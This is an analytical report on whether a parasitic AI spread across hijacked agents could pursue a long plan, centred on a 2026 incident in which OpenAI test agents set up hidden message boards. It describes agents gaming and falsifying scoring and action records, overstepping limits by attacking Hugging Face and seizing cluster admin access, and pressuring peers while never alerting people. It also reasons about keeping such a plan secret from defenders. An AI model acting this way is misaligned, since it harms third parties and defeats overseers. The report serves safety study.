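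Software is also unusually easy to resume, since nearly all of the work is in the files. In a plan to deceive people, much of what matters isn't recorded that way. A new host might find an unanswered email and be unable to tell whether the recipient was busy or suspicious. Hosts that work afresh can adapt at every step, but they can also repeat a mistake or abandon a sound approach whose purpose they can't see.

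### Traces without a plan

The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" in the 1950s to explain how termites build. A termite drops a pellet of mud, which prompts other termites to add theirs. A pillar grows, although no termite has a plan of the nest. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) gives a general account with four parts: an agent that acts, a medium, a trace that the action leaves in the medium, and a rule linking the trace to later actions. The medium can be a termite mound, a wiki or a software repository.

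Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested a simple version with language models. They gave four agents a shared store but described it to each agent as its own workspace. Two agents each had half of a calculation and needed the other's result to finish. Their instructions did not mention other agents.

Two researchers independently set up versions of an experiment in which two agents shared traces. Both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one setup and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store instead, the two never both succeeded in 50 runs of either setup, so their joint success depended on the shared traces.

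Whether agents used each other's entries depended on small details of the setup. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs when told to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only one of 50 runs without that instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never did, even with the instruction. The task descriptions also used matching names for the two halves, which made the missing result easy to recognize.

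Most importantly, Abrahamsson and colleagues had designed the two halves to fit together. Evolution did something similar for the termites. In 2014, Harvard researchers demonstrated small robots that build structures without a leader, but people had developed the robots' rules. A parasitic AI would need rules under which ordinary responses to traces gradually add up to the intended result. Selection alone probably wouldn't produce such rules, because it favors whatever spreads.

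A natural example comes from an OpenAI evaluation, where agents wrote thousands of pages on a public German wiki between May and July 2026. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, treats this as stigmergy because the agents responded to marks on the pages and no controller decided who should act next. The agents settled on common formats within a day. But among 510 groups with recorded progress, Lütje found no robust link between how much they coordinated and how far they got. The records are incomplete and don't show whether answers were correct, so coordination may still have helped some of the agents.

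A parasitic AI could combine several of these arrangements. The compiler project gave every session the same short goal, kept its history in a shared store and let each agent choose its next step. A parasite that did the same would put only the goal and the store's location in the identity file, where they are most likely to last.

### What a parasite would have to replace

The software projects ran under much better conditions than a parasitic AI could expect. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and other feedback, and found that the tests had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem. A hijacked agent could use existing tests when writing code, but it would have no test for whether an owner has become suspicious. When an Anthropic engineer wanted one agent to grade another's designs, he first had to write specific criteria for what makes a design good.

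Only the project's own agents and staff could change the repositories, and the version history let people undo mistakes. A parasitic AI would probably have to use somebody else's repository, wiki or account, which the owner could delete or lock the hosts out of. A defender who found it could also change the plan stored there.

Carlini's agents worked only on the compiler, but a hijacked host would also have its owner's work to do. If each host could spare only 5% of a session, a project of 2,000 full sessions would need 40,000. A thousand hosts running one session a day could supply these in 40 days, so the number of sessions alone isn't prohibitive. But Carlini's agents spent significant time at the start of each session finding out where the project stood. If that took more than 5% of a host's session, the host would have no time left to work on the project.

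People also supervised the projects. Cursor's browser system needed no intervention during its week-long run, but Lin's team changed the instructions between runs after an early version had settled on a design that couldn't grow into a full browser. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product whose code was written entirely by agents over five months, and sums up the division of labor as "Humans steer. Agents execute." Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, similarly argued in a review of Anthropic's compiler that automating the writing of code makes design and stewardship more important, according to the summary in *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

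Models have improved since these projects began, so agents may now need less of this help. A parasitic AI would have to get the help it still needed from its hosts, or from a person who wanted it to succeed.

### Long work and strategy

Building a compiler is long work, but it involves little strategy. Nobody was trying to stop the agents, and the tests stayed the same unless Carlini changed them. The agents could also make mistakes in public and fix them later. Cursor found that its system worked faster when it tolerated a small, steady number of errors. A plan against people who would stop it if they knew about it can't tolerate errors this way, because the agents can't take back a suspicious email.

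Such a plan must stay secret for as long as it runs. If each of the compiler's 2,000 sessions had carried a 0.1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of finishing them all unnoticed would have been about 14%. The damage from discovery also depends on how the plan is stored. A defender who finds a host carrying the whole plan learns all of it, and one who finds a host that uses a shared store learns where the rest is. Liu's results support keeping a complete record, but that record would also be the most useful thing a defender could find.

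Timing is another difficulty, because an agent usually runs only when its owner wants it to. If three particular hosts must act in the same hour, and each is active for two random hours a day, the chance that all three are active in a given hour is 1 in 1,728. If each role could be filled by any of 100 hosts, the chance that at least one is active for every role is above 99.9%. Timing is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when a plan depends on access that few hosts have.

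Opponents also respond to failed attempts. An owner may change a password, warn colleagues or remove the host, which makes a second attempt less likely to succeed than the first. If the hosts in the 24-hour example could not retry any piece, their chance of success would fall from 34% to 10%.

Hosts that make a new plan each time could adapt to such changes, but they would first have to recognize them. An account might be closed because its owner had switched services or because the owner had discovered the parasite, and a host with no memory of earlier events would have little evidence to tell which.

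## What OpenAI's agents achieved through a shared message board in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI worked together for several days on a project that no person had given them. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No parasitic AI was involved, but the incident is a rare large-scale test of whether agents can pursue a plan that none of them holds in full.

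The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI set the scope of the study, which mostly covers July 7 to 13, and could remove non-public details before publication.

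### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

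OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. About 95% of those that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents installed software from the same internal repository, where they could see traces of one another's activity. They could also create folders there, so they wrote messages in the folder names.

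Agents had been leaving each other notes in this repository since May, when one of them asked for a missing file during a training run. On July 6, OpenAI erased the board that had grown out of these notes when it rebuilt the repository after an outage. By July 8, agents had started new boards.

### From a request for help to a division of labor

The main board began late on July 8 with an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to use had no effect on anything else in the program, and it posted a request for ideas in just a few words. Other agents found the board and seemed to understand such short messages at once, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

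Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for use of the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this check, although OpenAI's version didn't include it and they could have received full marks by submitting their answers. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify it, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

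About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, and asked for notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent could take over the research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent learned from the file that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of code, so it didn't inspect it again. The handoff was much fuller than the short notes in Liu's text games, and PHASEONE10841 was still running and could answer questions.

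The successor reasoned that it should delegate. It chose to replace the programs that agents had to break into with easier ones, tamper with the records of what agents had done, and tamper with the scoring. It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of them. It also asked two agents to check one of its early reports. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

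Most messages were not orders, however. The investigators sorted the board's traffic from July 7 to 13 into these groups:

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, holds and vetoes | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The sorting classed only about 5% of the messages as coordination. It relied largely on how a message began, so it missed assignments that agents sent as replies. Still, the agents used the board mainly to ask questions and share what they knew.

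### Holds, mailboxes and signatures

Agents soon needed ways to avoid interfering with one another. One agent could "own" a shared file, and others could post HOLD to pause an action or VETO to forbid it. Once, a file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. Another agent on the team had a copy, but the team allowed only the owner to change the file. The second agent looked up how long the team had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one posted a veto. When the owner came back, it thanked the second agent.

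The agents didn't always coordinate this well. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another found that somebody had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD, so its next job would run the wrong program. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that a colleague's programs were blocking its team's work and that the colleague had ignored requests to pause.

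The board also became too large for any agent to view all at once. By the evening of July 9, less than a day after the first message, the list of its top-level entries had reached 14 megabytes. At about four characters per token, that is 3.5 million tokens, several times the size of a million-token context window. Much of the list probably consisted of fragments of files, which agents had to split across many entries. But the messages alone would eventually have been too long, since 60,000 messages of 150 characters come to more than two million tokens. The project went on although each agent read only a small part of the board.

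Some agents dealt with this by creating mailboxes, folders in which others could leave messages for them. The first mailbox, created on July 9, never received a message. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others slowly began using its mailbox. A third agent then noticed a mailbox, reasoned that its own would be easier to read than the main list, and made one too. By July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

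Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 an agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. An agent would publish a key that others could use to check that later messages came from whoever had published it. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The signatures only helped if agents checked them, and one agent accepted a signed order without doing so. Signatures also couldn't show who had published a key, which would matter more on a board that a defender could join.

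### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer works. An agent called 49903 realized that agents could get around this by leaving behind a small program that, when scoring began, would post a message to the board, where agents still running could read it. The agent that left the program would learn nothing itself and might fail its task if the program malfunctioned.

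Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it on July 9. Some set off the program by accident and had to apologize for the false alarm. A few got a message back from the scoring process, but it contained little detail. The effort then stalled until the successor of PHASEONE10841 put other agents in charge of it and told them to recruit volunteers with little budget left. On July 11, about half a dozen agents gave one recruit technical help, and the recruit's program reported the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. Later agents used this to aim their own programs more precisely. By then, 49903 had removed its own program a few minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

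Recruiters could be insistent. When one agent tried to put off a risky experiment it had promised to join, another told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have gone ahead. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to sacrifice itself. In another experiment, a volunteer tried to trigger a reset of its own computer and never came back. The others posted warnings against repeating the attempt.

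Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents using the group's work without contributing to it. Agents often shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. A parasitic AI might not need this kind of generosity, because any risk a hijacked agent took by sharing would fall mostly on its owner's work.

### How hundreds of agents changed course

The attack on Hugging Face began with a minor request on July 9, when PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on the site and asked whether anyone had credentials for it. The next day, an agent called 38148c found and posted working credentials that other people had exposed on the internet. Early on July 11, the same agent discovered a way to read private data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board. That afternoon, a third agent, JAN183411, gained much deeper access and became one of the main coordinators.

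The share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% on July 11. The successor of PHASEONE10841 wasn't one of the main coordinators, although it sent some related assignments. It hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign of a connection.

An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor as a reason, and 21 mentioned helping others. The investigators did not check the AI's labels closely, but the labels suggest that most agents read the board, saw a project that might be useful and joined. This combines two of the four arrangements for a long plan: a shared store and agents that work out their own next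 steps.

The agents' original instructions had little effect on any of this. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but most continued. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and according to OpenAI some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person, and at most six that considered it.

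This is a form of drift, since the agents were originally told to use one particular flaw in one program. OpenAI quotes an agent that noticed the change and wrote that the group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Such drift would help a parasite trying to draw hosts away from their owners' work, but they could just as easily drift away from the parasite's goal.

### What the group gained and where it failed

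The investigators think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to break into, although they never got the test to use one. They also made shared tools, monitored their own computers and learned part of how the scorer ran. The scorer project is the clearest example of a task that no agent could have done alone, because no agent could keep working after its own submission.

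Agents could also test one another's theories. Their computers sometimes reset without warning, and agents first suspected a lack of memory. Others reported resets that happened with plenty of memory free, so the group dropped the theory, and one agent built an automatic system to record exactly when resets occurred. But another agent saw two waves of resets and assumed they came on a regular schedule. It persuaded others to hurry their experiments before a third wave, which didn't arrive when predicted.

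Good documentation seems to have mattered as much as discovery. At least three agents had apparently found a way to falsify the record of their actions before another agent posted the method that most others adopted. That agent posted a ready-to-use package, which the earlier ones don't seem to have done. The most influential post on the board, by the investigators' measure, was also a bundle of code. This fits the earlier experiments in which written methods were most useful when an agent could follow them directly.

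By July 13, the group had not found the general cheat it was looking for, and OpenAI notes that the effort did not improve the agents' scores. The agents' false belief about the scorer was hard to test because an agent couldn't see its own result. A shared false belief is also what one would expect from a group whose members nearly all run on the same model. Adding hundreds of agents produced many more ways to get past the imaginary check but did not correct the assumption that the check existed.

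At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. The eleven agents that an AI analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

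The board survived. An agent that helped introduce signed messages became an important coordinator on July 13, and a later group of agents rediscovered the board and began signing their messages too. Between July 13 and 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's responders then stopped the tests and, according to its technical report, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Removing a group's leaders may therefore end a project without ending the group, if the shared board remains and new agents keep arriving.

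### Skeptical readings

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. The July attack may well have been unusual, but unapproved communication among agents is less so. OpenAI's agents had been setting up improvised boards since May, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

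The group had several planners at any one time, and the most important ones changed as the work changed. A few coordinators handed out much of the work, which could be read as ordinary central planning. But even the successor of PHASEONE10841, which came closest to running the whole project, sent only about a tenth of the assignments and didn't direct the attack. Agents also invented mailboxes and proposed the scorer programs without orders from it. The incident doesn't show that a long plan can work without any planners.

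Some of the apparent organization may have been imitation, as agents wrote about teams, owners, phases and deadlines as though they worked for a large company. But messages on the board sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent with access to an email account considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for permission. It worried that this would be deceptive and asked the others to consent or veto. Agent 38148c, which had made two of the main discoveries in the attack, vetoed the email, and the first agent dropped the idea.

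A more serious doubt is how much cooperation helped. The investigators acknowledge that some of it may have distracted the agents from their goals. They also had no comparable group of agents that ran equally long without a board, so they couldn't separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of a huge amount of computing. Individual agents made the main discoveries, and the transcripts show that later agents built on them. For example, JAN183411 extended an attack that had started with another agent's request and a third agent's credentials. This supports the view that a group can pool access and spread methods, but it's weaker evidence that the group could reason better than its best member.

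AI also did most of the investigation. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators warn that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied. To test whether their records were complete, they tried to trace 100 random messages to the exact actions that posted them, and succeeded with 93. The scale of the exchange is therefore fairly certain, but the agents' motives are less certain.

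### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had earlier used DseWiki, the public German programming wiki that Lütje studied. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they made more than 15,000 edits to it in May and June 2026. *OpenAI Agents Hijacked a German Wiki* (Slashdot, 2026) cites a count of 18,000 messages, some about getting around sandbox restrictions. *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (TechSpot, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the agents also shared answers there. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had used the site to coordinate.

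The wiki belonged to somebody else and was open to the public, so it is closer than the internal repository to what a parasitic AI would probably have to use. According to Stanciuc, nobody detected the edits until late August, so a large shared store can stay publicly visible for months without being noticed if few people visit it. Lütje's results do not establish how much the agents gained from the wiki.

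### How a parasite's hosts would differ

The July agents had several advantages that a parasitic AI would have to do without:

| | OpenAI's agents | Hosts of a parasitic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nearly all the same | Whatever each owner has chosen |
| Work | Similar tests, many of them impossible | Unrelated jobs for different owners |
| Running time | Many ran for days, some with very large budgets | Often short sessions that an owner can end |
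| Reason to cooperate | Help with their own tests | Planted text that serves another goal |
| Meeting place | A repository that all of them already used | A site or file that hosts must be able to find |
| Safeguards | Reduced for the test | Usually those of a commercial product |

The agents' common interest was probably their most important advantage. When an agent found the board, it already had an impossible task and could see others working on the same problem, so it had a reason to join before anyone asked. A hijacked email assistant's only reason to join would be the text in its files. It would also need more detailed messages, because it wouldn't share the background that let the July agents understand a few abbreviated words.

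Long runs made the coordinators' work much easier. The successor of PHASEONE10841 could assign a task, wait for the result and assign the next one without losing its context. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the board. A parasite's coordinator that ran only in short sessions would have to work out the state of the project from notes at the start of each one, and the July record soon became too large for that.

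OpenAI believes that the training that made its agents defer to one another also led them to improvise message boards, and the main model had trained while the earlier board existed. Erasing that board on July 6 couldn't remove the habit, because the habit was in the model's weights. A parasitic AI has no weights of its own, so defenders could eliminate it by deleting both its shared store and the text in its hosts' files.

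Safeguards might prevent much of this. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and harness from ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hijacked agents would usually run under such protections, but OpenAI's comparison didn't test agents with poisoned memory files.

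None of the July agents had been hijacked, but some took on goals from strangers. The agent that gave up its doubts after reading "GO" had no way to know whether the sender had any authority. OpenAI says its agents weren't discerning enough about whom they worked with, and it is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. If that works, a parasitic AI would find it harder to recruit hosts and to get them to obey one another.
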